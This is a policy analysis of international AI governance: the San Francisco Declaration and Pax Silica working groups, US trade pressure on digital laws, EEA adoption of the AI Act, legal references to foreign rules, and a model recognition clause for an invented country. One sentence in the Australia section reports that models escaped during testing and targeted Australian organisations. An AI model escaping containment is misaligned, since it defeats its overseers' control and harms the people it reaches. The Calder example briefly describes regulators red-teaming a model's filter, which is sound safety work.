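On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today printed the full text, which is about a page long and consists mostly of definitions. The signers agree to define sensitive technology as goods, software, materials and know-how that AI supply chains need and whose theft or misuse could do serious harm. Their definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications. They affirm that protecting both is a "shared endeavor".

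The signers' only new commitment is to set up working groups. The declaration has no deadline, budget, secretariat or penalty. It also creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export regime, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes. The signers did not settle on a name for the technology. The declaration uses "super intelligence" throughout, and a footnote explains that for some participants the phrase means artificial intelligence.

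Nothing in the agreement limits a signer's safety rules, so Australia could have made pre-release testing compulsory the day after signing without breaking any commitment. Some of the wording could still be used to argue against such a rule. The signers stress coordinated efforts against "non-market policies and practices" and want a "level playing field", and an American negotiator could claim that a testing rule that in practice binds only American companies conflicts with both aims. The signers also reaffirm cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access", and a developer's lawyers might use that phrase to describe a law that makes the company open its model to foreign testers.

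Safety officials can quote the same texts. Frontier model weights easily fit the definition of sensitive technology, so a signatory can defend rules on securing and testing them as part of the shared endeavour. In the founding document, the *Pax Silica Declaration* (Lithuanian government's copy), members also recognize that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security.

The working groups matter more than the declaration's text, which does not name them. In an accompanying note, the State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy frameworks, AI adoption in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, safe harbours and supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. Three days after the signing, the UAE's state news agency, WAM, still called the groups "proposed" in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Participants had discussed possible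 deliverables for the next six months, to about May 2027.

Earlier American texts suggest what a group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" would want. In June thirty-five countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in which they support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Presenting it, Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". India had signed a bilateral version in February. According to Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*, Helberg described that version as a pledge by both sides to "adopt and mainstream" such regimes, which is much stronger than the "support" and "aim to" of the June statement. Officials asked what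 their country has signed should consult the document, not the American summary of it.

The June statement does not define which rules would fail the test. A working group could do so by drafting common principles. If a country agreed to those principles, critics would quote them against its testing bill in parliament. A smaller state's representative in the group should therefore try to have the principles say that safety testing is compatible with innovation before anyone proposes the opposite.

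Before the EU joined Pax Silica, France and several other governments wanted to know whether the founding declaration would weaken the EU's autonomy, notably over export controls and the screening of foreign investment. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission consulted the State Department and confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force and would not interfere with the EU's internal decisions. Any signer of the San Francisco text could likewise ask Washington whether that text would weaken its autonomy over safety law, and publish the answer.

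UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* cited a *Financial Times* report that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. No news coverage up to early December reports that any of them did, so the count should stay at ten until a government announces otherwise. Fourteen of the twenty-four countries that belonged to Pax Silica in June had not signed either.

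American policy towards its partners is hard to plan around. *What Should Be Done*, from the commentary newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that the safety standard Washington is reportedly writing for model releases will ever be public. The most serious American diplomacy on AI risk may also be with China, in talks where Pax Silica partners have no seat. According to VOA, US and Chinese officials have discussed ways of sharing test methods and an emergency mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The mechanism was not yet working in mid-November.

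### American states

California, New York and Illinois ask nothing of foreign governments. The US Constitution bars them from making treaties, but they can sign non-binding memoranda, and California has signed many. Foreign ministries mostly get public documents from them, such as the safety frameworks that California's law requires.

Illinois will require public audit summaries, which neither of the other two demands. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Chilean officials will be able to read the summaries on the same day as officials in Illinois. If the summaries turn out to be vague, Chile will have lost nothing by waiting to see them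 before drafting an audit rule.

OpenAI, like the White House, wants Congress to override the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation specifies this override far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the proposal depends. If Congress enacted the override first, it could remove the state duties years before the federal ones worked. Other countries can therefore use the state laws as a source of information while they last, but the laws are a poor basis for a foreign statute.

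### The European Union

The EU can enforce rules against developers, but it cannot secure access to models for other countries, and its own access depends on decisions in Washington and San Francisco. On 3 December 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). At the same conference, Mistral AI and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, promised to build European computing capacity together. That might one day give other countries an alternative supplier.

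The EU asks more of its closer partners. Norway has to adopt the AI Act itself. Canada has a looser arrangement, a Digital Partnership whose ministerial council first met in Montreal on 8 December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and the Commission's Henna Virkkunen co-chaired the meeting. The EU has similar partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore. None of these partnerships obliges the partner to copy the AI Act, and each gives the partner's officials a regular meeting where they can ask what the AI Office is planning.

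*The European Union sets out its International Digital Strategy*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the Union as a "stable and reliable partner". This is fair as a description of EU procedure. The AI Omnibus changed important dates, but it went through a public legislative process that a foreign ministry could follow. Nobody outside the US government could have followed the drafting of the June export directive in the same way.

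The EU's relations with Washington are unsettled. France called Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly favoured joining, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own when the Commission signed for the EU in June. The Commission presented this as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*. The European Commission (2026) has also welcomed the European Parliament's call for the EU to "remain sovereign" in enforcing its digital laws. A government that ties its own rules to the EU's is betting that the Commission will keep enforcing those laws independently when faced with tariffs.

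### Trade pressure on digital rules

The United States has repeatedly used trade talks to press allies over their digital laws. Its demands are usually public, but it is harder to establish why a government then gave way, or seemed to.

Canada is the clearest case. It had passed a 3 percent tax on the revenue that large digital companies earn from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada said it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. The events were close enough together to link the concession to the threat without relying on anonymous sources. Canada gained little from the concession. In August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent, and in October Trump ended the talks again, this time over a television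 advertisement.

South Korea made a broader promise in a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, saying that its laws on digital services, including rules for online platforms and fees for using networks, would not discriminate against American companies or create "unnecessary barriers" for them. The promise does not mention the AI Basic Act, which came into force on schedule ten weeks later. The Korean government did promise not to impose fines for at least the first year. It said the delay would give companies time to prepare, and Korean start-ups had wanted it too, so the delay does not show whether American pressure played a part.

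The European case is the most complicated. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network fees. On 19 November the Commission proposed the delays to the AI Act that became the AI Omnibus. Five days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. American pressure had begun well before Lutnick spoke and may have contributed to the delays, but European companies had also lobbied for them, and the technical standards that the high-risk rules rely on were late. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on frontier models, the part of the Act that matters most to American developers.

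The closest example involving rules on frontier developers is Britain's missing AI bill. The evidence that ministers wanted to please Washington comes from unnamed party sources.

The proven concessions concern taxes, network fees and platform rules, all of which cost American companies money or change how they run their business. A request for a copy of a report already filed in Brussels does neither and may well go unnoticed, but Washington would certainly notice a threat to close a market. An official who hears that Washington objects to any regulatory duty should ask for the objection in writing, because without a record the government cannot later tell its parliament what it gave up or what it got in return.

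### Bargaining as a group

In a Project Syndicate commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements. These would include compulsory testing before deployment and independent audits. The group would also share testing facilities and an incident monitoring system, and would agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

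How much of the world market such a group could withhold depends heavily on whether it includes the EU. By World Bank figures for 2024, Kenya accounts for about 0.1 percent of world output and Chile for about 0.3 percent. The economies that LaForge and Orr name account for a little under 30 percent, more than the United States, but only about 11 percent without the EU. Output is a crude measure of what a market is worth to an AI company, since spending on software is concentrated in rich countries, but the differences are large enough that the comparison would hold despite considerable error. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, though consumers bring in less money than companies do.

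A small state acting alone cannot simply copy the EU's penalties. If a country supplies 0.1 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover, a fine of 3 percent of that turnover, the EU's maximum rate, equals thirty years of sales there, and the company would leave rather than pay. A group of states that supplied 10 percent could impose the same fine, and the company would still have good reason to stay.

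Two governments have tried something like this on a small scale. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. The company restricted the image tool within days, and both governments had lifted their blocks by early February. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations in the same week, so the company's response cannot be attributed to the blocks alone. The blocks also concerned one feature of one product with many substitutes, and neither government had to ask its banks or ministries to give up anything they relied on.

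The main objection to the plan is that losing the models altogether would do far more harm. A speaker in a conversation published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists "shutting off their markets from American models" among the ways these countries could end up as useless allies with no edge of their own. In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson hopes that most of the value created by AI will go to the owners of the factories, skills and customer relationships it must be combined with, rather than to the AI companies. If he is right, a country that blocks a model loses much more than the company does, because the company forgoes only subscription fees. The company knows this and may wait for the government to give in. Meanwhile, people with foreign accounts and competitors abroad would keep using the model.

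The threat of a market boycott also targets only developers, who do not control access alone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, though the company would have preferred to sell. Davidson points out that AI companies gain from a bigger market, and advises smaller states to insist on the same commercial terms as American firms. Developers are therefore potential allies of these governments on access, and a boycott would antagonise them.

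A group could take a less drastic approach and apply its conditions only to government purchasing, which it controls, so that ordinary users lose nothing. It could also apply them only to new models, so that a developer that refuses could keep selling its older ones. Users would then fall months behind instead of losing access entirely, and a government could defend that for longer.

Some smaller states have more leverage through the AI supply chain than through their markets. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea and Japan make memory chips, materials and equipment that AI data centres need. The speaker published by 80,000 Hours would rather see these countries build on such bottlenecks, which make the dependence mutual. Using them as a threat would be at odds with the recent declaration by San Francisco's signers, including Japan and South Korea, that protecting these supply chains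 is a common cause. The United States could also use such leverage more easily. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal published by Lawfare, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits, and use control of chips and data centres to stop outsiders from undercutting them. A smaller state would do better inside such a group than outside it, but it would not write the rules.

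Another answer to the objection is to build a substitute first. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) warns that if mid-sized economies adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can withhold services or dictate terms, and that if they hold back, they fall behind economically and militarily. It proposes that these countries pool their resources to develop advanced AI. If a group had its own model that was nearly as good, it could refuse an unsafe one without losing too much. Building such a model would take years and a great deal of money, but LaForge and Orr want their market conditions in place for 2027.

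LaForge and Orr accept that agreement will be hard and point to nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents. The nuclear comparison weakens their case somewhat, because Washington and Moscow backed the central treaties. India, Japan and South Korea, all proposed members, signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks after the commentary's summary appeared. They could still set conditions for market access, but each would have to explain them to an American partner it had just joined. Leicht's worry that members would defect applies here, since the first country to drop the conditions would get the models and American goodwill.

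Regional groups avoid some of this because their members already meet. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024, but it is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that design and deploy AI. ASEAN works by consensus, and its members negotiate with Washington separately. Malaysia, for example, accepted limits on how it may charge American digital companies in a trade agreement of October 2025. The region's most promising joint projects are probably modest, such as common tests in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and one incident reporting form for all eleven members.

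The eight Nordic and Baltic countries have much more in common but less freedom to set their own rules. Six belong to the EU, and Norway and Iceland adopt most single-market law, so none of them can set its own conditions for the sale of general-purpose models without conflicting with the AI Act. They can pool testers, which makes sense because they have about 34 million people between them and developers have little commercial reason to test models in their languages. Their international commitments also differ. Finland, Norway and Sweden all belong to Pax Silica, but only Finland and Norway signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November.

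### Australia, Singapore and the UAE

Most governments end up working with several partners, and Australia, Singapore and the UAE are particularly visible examples. In September 2026, all three joined a call, initially backed by leaders of twenty-one countries and the Commission, for compulsory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Less than eight weeks later, the three signed in San Francisco.

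Australia, Singapore and the UAE each have good reasons for wanting both. Australian organisations were among the targets of the models that escaped during testing in the summer, and Australia also relies on the United States for its defence. Singapore has a Digital Partnership with the EU and was a founding member of Pax Silica, and many American technology companies run their Asian business from there. The UAE is building very large data centres that need American chips, and Washington has to license the exports. The Emirati delegate at the San Francisco meeting, Omran Sharaf, also discussed the security of advanced models with the president of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, so the supply-chain track is not entirely separate from safety.

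So far the two commitments are compatible because neither is binding, but they will be harder to reconcile as they become more detailed. The September call asks for compulsory testing and an international body. A White House adviser has said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to a headline in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. If the working group on policy frameworks drafts principles that treat compulsory testing as an obstacle to innovation, the three governments will have to object or abandon something they asked for in September. A trade or foreign ministry usually handles supply chains and a digital ministry handles AI safety, so each may sign a text that the other has not read.

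China is a second source of strain. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. Australia, Singapore and the UAE all trade heavily with China, and Chinese developers are the main source of powerful models that anyone can download. A smaller state that wants those developers to take part in joint testing one day has some reason to keep its supply-chain and safety commitments in separate documents.

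None of the three is listed among the signers of the Paris Declaration, which the organisers published six days before San Francisco and which includes promises on evaluation and incident reporting. This may only be because their leaders were not in Paris. Japan and Britain signed both documents within the week, so Washington evidently did not bar signers of the Declaration from signing the San Francisco document.

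For a ministry in this position, the easiest precaution is to keep a single list of every AI text the government has signed, with the exact wording of each on testing, audits and regulation, and to require one official's approval, after a check against the list, before the government signs a new one. The list will be useful by about May 2027, when the Pax Silica groups may have results, and again in June, when the governments that called for compulsory testing meet in Geneva.

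## Legal ways to connect national rules to foreign ones

Most of the texts on such a list are promises between governments, which no court will enforce against a company. To make a foreign rule binding at home, a ministry has to connect it to national law. It can adopt the rule by treaty, write its own version, cite the foreign text, accept compliance with the foreign rule as sufficient, or rely on the foreign law applying outside its own borders. The choice also determines who can change the rule later.

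### Taking over EU law by treaty

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have the tightest connection to EU rules. Under the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, a joint committee of the three countries and the EU adds new single-market laws to the treaty, and the three countries then have to make any EU regulation among them national law as it stands. According to a December 2024 note from Norway's digital ministry, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, Norway can change the text of the AI Act only through adaptations that the joint committee agrees to. The Storting, Norway's parliament, has to consent because the Act requires new legislation and funding.

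The AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement on 12 November 2026, and the ministry had no final date for putting it into Norwegian law, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). The government had hoped to have a law in force by late summer. Its draft, which went out for comment in June 2025, would make the EU regulation itself apply as Norwegian law, according to *Høringssvar* (2025), the reply from the industry association TEK Norge. Karianne Tung, then the responsible minister, said in August 2026 that she aimed to present a bill in spring 2027 if negotiations with the EU allowed, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). Teige's *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026) reports that on 30 October, although the Act was not yet Norwegian law, the government opened a consultation on the AI Omnibus, the EU's July amendment of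 the Act.

Part of the delay comes from a backlog. The joint committee usually meets eight times a year, and after its June meeting, 556 acts that already applied in the EU were still waiting to enter the agreement, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026). But the backlog can't explain all of the delay, because the committee can move quickly when it wants to. The GDPR applied in Norway in July 2018, less than two months after it applied in the EU.

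The AI Act raises a harder problem, because it gives the European Commission sole power to supervise developers of general-purpose models. For the three EFTA countries in the EEA, such powers normally go to a separate watchdog, the EFTA Surveillance Authority. In electricity regulation, for example, the EU's energy agency drafts decisions and the Authority adopts them for Norway. The ministry wrote in 2024 that the Commission's powers over models would need a broadly similar adaptation, and in November 2026 it was still assessing what adaptations to make.

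Norway's constitution normally requires a three-quarters majority in the Storting to transfer public power to an international body, although a simple majority is enough for minor transfers. Opponents of the electricity arrangement sued, arguing that the Storting had wrongly used the easier procedure, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. Transferring the power to fine AI developers or keep their models off the market could provoke the same argument.

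Since July, EU procedural rules have let the Commission take temporary measures against a developer before it formally opens a case, if serious harm is imminent. It can, for instance, keep a model off the market. Because the decision is still missing, such an order would not cover Norway. The Norwegian government would have to ask the developer to treat Norway the same way, and the developer could refuse.

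### Relying on the reach of EU law

For now, Norway is in the position that Switzerland chose. The EU's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, apply to a Norwegian company's chatbot if the company offers it in the EU, but not if it runs the chatbot only for Norwegian customers. The AI Act also covers foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output used in the EU. From December 2027, a Zurich company that uses software to screen job applicants for an office in Munich will have to meet the EU's rules on hiring software, unlike a competitor that screens only for Swiss offices.

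In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt existing laws, mostly sector by sector. It asked for a draft by the end of 2026. It did not plan to copy the EU's duties on frontier developers, which leaves Swiss regulators without a say in how the EU applies them.

Swiss companies may have a limited way to influence EU enforcement. Firms that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, and the Commission has to hear the complainant before it closes a penalty case. A Swiss firm that sells such a product in the EU should qualify. The Swiss government could help the firm collect evidence and write the complaint. This would cost far less than a supervisory office and might bring a Swiss problem to the attention of the only authority able to act on it.

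### Writing a similar statute

Korea wrote its own law with the EU's AI Act in mind. Like the EU law, Korea's AI Basic Act puts safety duties on the largest models and further duties on uses that can seriously affect people. The government set the threshold for the safety duties by decree at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The decree also requires that the model use the most advanced technology and pose a wide and serious risk. Companies whose models meet these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, keep a system for handling incidents and report to the science ministry. When the law took effect, Korean officials said that no model, domestic or foreign, yet met the criteria.

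Korea can change that threshold by decree, without asking Brussels. It can also write guidance for its own industry, which Norway can do only within limits set elsewhere. But Korean officials have to interpret the law alone, and Korean penalties are small. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while the EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million. The similarity between the Korean and EU rules also has no legal effect, so a developer with a complete EU safety file has not complied with Korean law unless the Korean ministry accepts the file.

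A country can also fit foreign ideas into its existing laws. Most of the binding rules that Schwab and colleagues found arose more or less this way. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in their study apply without defining general-purpose AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies had their mandates before anyone regulated it. Incident reports go through channels built for other purposes. Adapting existing law is quick, but a bank's report about a faulty chatbot may then go to a financial supervisor whose form has no field for the model's name, and nobody who works on models will see it.

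### Citing a foreign text

A statute can adopt a foreign rule by citing it instead of rewriting it. A fixed reference adopts the text as it stood on a certain date, so later changes abroad have no effect. A moving reference adopts the text "as amended from time to time", so a foreign amendment also changes domestic law.

Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a moving reference. It offers a defence to companies that find their own violations and substantially follow the "most recent version" of a guide to generative AI from NIST, the US federal standards agency. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework behind that guide. If NIST rewrites the guide too, the Texas defence changes without a vote by the state legislature.

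When several countries' laws cite the same standard, they achieve one form of what *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls regulatory interoperability. This costs the state little, but standards bodies often charge for their documents, so people may have to pay to read what the law requires of them. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that toy-safety standards formed part of EU law, so the Commission had been wrong to refuse to release them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is free to read, but its drafters wrote it as one voluntary way to show compliance. A national statute that orders companies to follow it would make it the only way. A country can avoid this by treating the Code as the EU does, as accepted evidence that a developer has met a duty stated elsewhere.

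The AI Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), which amended the AI Act, shows what can go wrong with either kind of reference. Suppose two countries had adopted the whole AI Act by reference in August 2025, one fixing the text at that date and the other following later changes.

| Subject | Fixed reference, August 2025 | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software and similar high-risk systems | Full duties since 2 August 2026 | Full duties from 2 December 2027 |
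| AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level, as best they can | Companies must take measures to support it |
| General-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025 | The same duties and dates |

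The country whose law referred to a fixed version of the EU's rules had nine days between the amendment's publication and the start of its rules on hiring software. Its companies then had to meet requirements for which the technical standards were late, while a Spanish competitor had sixteen more months to comply. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for the EU's delay. The ban on "nudification" tools, which the EU added after the tools came into widespread use, never became part of the country's law.

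The country with the moving reference got the extra time and the new ban without a vote in its parliament. It also adopted some changes that make sense only inside the EU. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases in which companies can skip certain AI Act duties because EU product law already gives the same protection, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The amendment also moved AI-enabled machinery largely out of the AI Act, to rules that the Commission will write under the EU's Machinery Regulation. A country that cites the AI Act but lacks the EU's product laws loses these duties without a replacement.

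The rules on frontier developers stayed the same in both countries. A country that wants only these rules can cite just the chapter of the Act that contains them, which exposes it to fewer foreign changes. It should also say whether its reference covers the Commission's procedural rules and guidelines, since these are separate texts and amending them doesn't amend the Act.

### The constitutional objection to moving references

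The objection to a moving reference is that it lets a foreign legislature use lawmaking power that the constitution gives to the country's own parliament. Voters in the adopting country cannot remove the people who write the amendments. They may also have trouble finding the current law, especially if the new text exists only in a foreign language.

Courts disagree on whether one legislature may adopt another's future rules. Most of the cases concern legislatures within one country. Austria's Constitutional Court has long held that a legislature may not do this, while Germany's allows it within limits. In 1968 Canada's Supreme Court let the federal parliament apply provincial transport rules as the provinces amended them, reasoning that parliament had adopted the rules and had not given away its power. In Australia, a regulation made under a statute may not adopt future changes to an outside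 document unless the statute allows it. Adopting a foreign country's future law is harder to defend than any of these, because citizens cannot vote for the foreign legislature.

The best defence of a reference to foreign rules is that parliament can repeal it at any time, but that depends on somebody at home reading the amendments. The 2026 amendment runs to 41 pages and mixes relief for companies with a new prohibition, so a parliament that disliked one part would have had to notice quickly and legislate around it.

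The Windsor Framework between Britain and the EU gives Northern Ireland a moving reference, meaning that certain EU product laws apply there as the EU amends them. Thirty of the Assembly's ninety members can ask the British government to stop an amendment. They first tried in December 2024, over chemical labels, but the government decided that the conditions had not been met. An entirely new EU law applies only if the EU–UK Joint Committee decides to add it. A draft decision of the committee covers only the articles of the AI Act that amend EU laws on vehicles, marine equipment and railways, so it would bring in none of the duties on frontier models. An Assembly committee received notice of the AI Act six days after its publication and opened no inquiry, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Published EU Acts*.

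For most countries, a fixed reference that a minister can update by order is probably the better choice. The minister publishes the foreign amendment with a short explanation, and parliament has a set period to reject the update. The national law lags the EU's by some weeks, but a named person has decided on each change and can answer for it. If the ministry cannot spare anyone to read the amendments, the fixed text will become outdated, and the country would do better to refer to less of the foreign law.

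### Recognition and two precedents

Recognition leaves both countries' rules as they are. Regulators outside AI already use it, and some share assessment work without adopting recognition.

Medicines regulators have a well-developed system of shared assessment. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland began what is now the Access Consortium in 2007, and Britain joined in 2020. A company applies to sell a new drug in at least two of the five countries. Their regulators divide the review, so that one may examine the manufacturing data while another examines the clinical trials. They comment on each other's reports and put their questions to the company together. Each regulator then decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

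An official planning something similar for frontier models would lack several things that medicines regulators take for granted. In all five countries it is illegal to sell a new drug without approval, so companies have to apply to the regulator. Applications follow a standard international format, and scientists broadly agree on how a trial shows that a drug works, whereas evaluators of frontier models have no such agreement. A drug also stays the same after approval, but a developer can change a model or the filters around it overnight. The division of labour does carry over. Three small institutes could split one safety file between them, and each government would still decide for itself.

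The other precedent shows that recognition can end for reasons unrelated to how a country supervises its markets. EU law requires investment firms to trade many shares on EU venues or on foreign ones that the Commission has declared equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission found that Swiss stock exchanges met the standard, but it limited the decision to one year and linked any extension to progress on a wider agreement about Switzerland's relations with the EU. It extended the decision by six months, then let recognition lapse on 30 June 2019 because Switzerland still had not signed the agreement.

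When the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in 2019, Switzerland had a response ready. It barred EU venues from trading Swiss companies' shares, which took those shares outside the EU's restriction on where its investment firms could trade, and trading moved to Zurich. A smaller state in a dispute over AI would rarely have anything similar to withhold, because few have a frontier developer. It would also be less exposed to losing recognition, since it would usually be the one granting it, and the EU would lose little if it stopped. But it would run the same risk as Switzerland if it wanted the EU to accept work from its own testing laboratories. In 2021, the EU declined to update an agreement on product testing, and Swiss makers of medical devices had to appoint representatives inside the EU.

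The expiry date made the decision easy for the Commission, which only had to do nothing. A state that grants or seeks recognition should prefer an open-ended decision that someone must withdraw, with reasons, to end it.

### What Caputo and colleagues proposed for Britain

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported the conclusions of an expert meeting in Oxford. It came out in December 2024, when ministers still expected to introduce a frontier AI bill soon. Caputo and colleagues thought Britain had to cover foreign developers but would overreach if it tried to police them all, so they proposed relying on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keeping a power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

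One proposal would limit a British AI safety law to developers whose models threaten Britain with "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects". American competition law uses a similar test for conduct abroad, so courts have some experience with it. The test would cover developers with no British office, but Britain might not be able to collect fines from them.

Caputo and colleagues also wanted an international system in which evaluators and regulators give one another safety assurances, and they accepted that no country could build it alone. They suggested offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers that publish their models' weights, hoping they would join the regime voluntarily. These offers need no statute, but the rest of the proposal depended on a bill that Britain has yet to introduce and on foreign regulators being able to give assurances. The proposal is more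 practical now than when they made it in December 2024, because the EU's duties on frontier models have since begun to apply.

### A recognition clause for an invented state

Calder is an invented country of six million people with its own language and an AI regulator with five staff. In plain language, its clause could read as follows.

1. The minister keeps a public list of foreign laws that count, and states which Calderan duties each one covers. The EU's rules on models with systemic risk cover risk assessment, testing, security and incident reporting. California's law covers only the duty to publish a safety framework. Any government may ask the minister to add its law, and the test is the same for all: an authority must be able to inspect developers and punish them.
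2. A developer that complies with a listed law need not write a separate assessment for Calder. Within fifteen days of releasing a model there, it sends the regulator the documents it gave the foreign authority. It adds a signed statement of every difference between the model and safeguards it offers in Calder and those it offers abroad, and names a local agent who can receive legal papers.
3. The developer sends Calder each incident report on the day it files it abroad. It tells the regulator within five days if a foreign authority opens a case against it or orders it to change the model.
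4. The regulator may still test the model, ask how people in Calder use it and require changes that deal with a local risk, such as weak safeguards in Calderan. It may demand source code only in a specific investigation and must keep the code confidential.
5. If a model threatens substantial and foreseeable harm in Calder, the regulator may suspend its sale for thirty days. Only a court may extend the suspension.
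6. When a listed law changes, the minister has ninety days to accept the new version or reject it, and tells parliament why. Until then the old version counts.
7. The minister may take a law off the list if the foreign authority has lost its powers, has stopped using them or no longer covers the risk. The minister must publish the evidence and give six months' notice, and developers may appeal. A listing never expires by itself. A developer that files false documents loses recognition at once.

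Paragraph 1 lists duties one by one because foreign laws cover different things. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that the central categories of California's law, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's. The open invitation to other governments is there because World Trade Organization rules on services let a country recognise one partner's certificates but require it to give others a fair chance to show that theirs deserve the same.

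Paragraph 2 puts the duty on the developer because the Commission must keep companies' files confidential and could seldom forward them. The developer can send its own documents to anyone.

Ridgeway, an invented developer in Seattle, follows the EU's Code and releases a model in the EU and Calder on 1 March 2028. Two weeks later its agent delivers the report Ridgeway filed in Brussels, along with the statement of differences. In the statement, Ridgeway discloses that its filter for dangerous requests works in the EU's official languages but that it has never tested the filter in Calderan. The five officials spend a fortnight sending the model dangerous requests in Calderan rather than repeating the EU's work on biological weapons. They find that the model refuses far fewer of these requests than in English, and use paragraph 4 to require a better filter. Ridgeway makes the change because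 it costs much less than a full assessment.

In June the Commission asks Ridgeway for more information about a break-in during testing and then opens a case. Calder learns of the case within five days. Recognition continues, because an open case shows that the EU's authority is using its powers. If Ridgeway had refused to follow the Code, it could still use the clause by sending Calder the evidence of compliance with the Act that it gave the Commission. A company that had never sold in the EU would have to write an assessment for Calder or stay out of Calder's market.

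The clause is weakest if the EU stops enforcing its rules. Suppose the Commission, under pressure in a trade dispute, announces that it will no longer open cases against American developers. The minister can remove the EU from the list, and six months later Ridgeway would owe Calder its own assessment, which Calder's five staff could not check. Ridgeway may also decide that a market of six million isn't worth the effort. Calder would therefore need a backup plan before it passed the clause, such as an agreement with a partner country's institute to review the assessment, or rules that its banks and hospitals could apply without help. Without one, the minister would probably leave the EU on the list despite the lack of enforcement.

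### Trade agreements and source code

Calder's limit on demands for source code reflects clauses that many countries have accepted in trade agreements. Governments wrote them to stop one another from making foreign companies reveal their software in return for market access.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company of another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts can still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The United States and Japan agreed nearly the same text in 2019.

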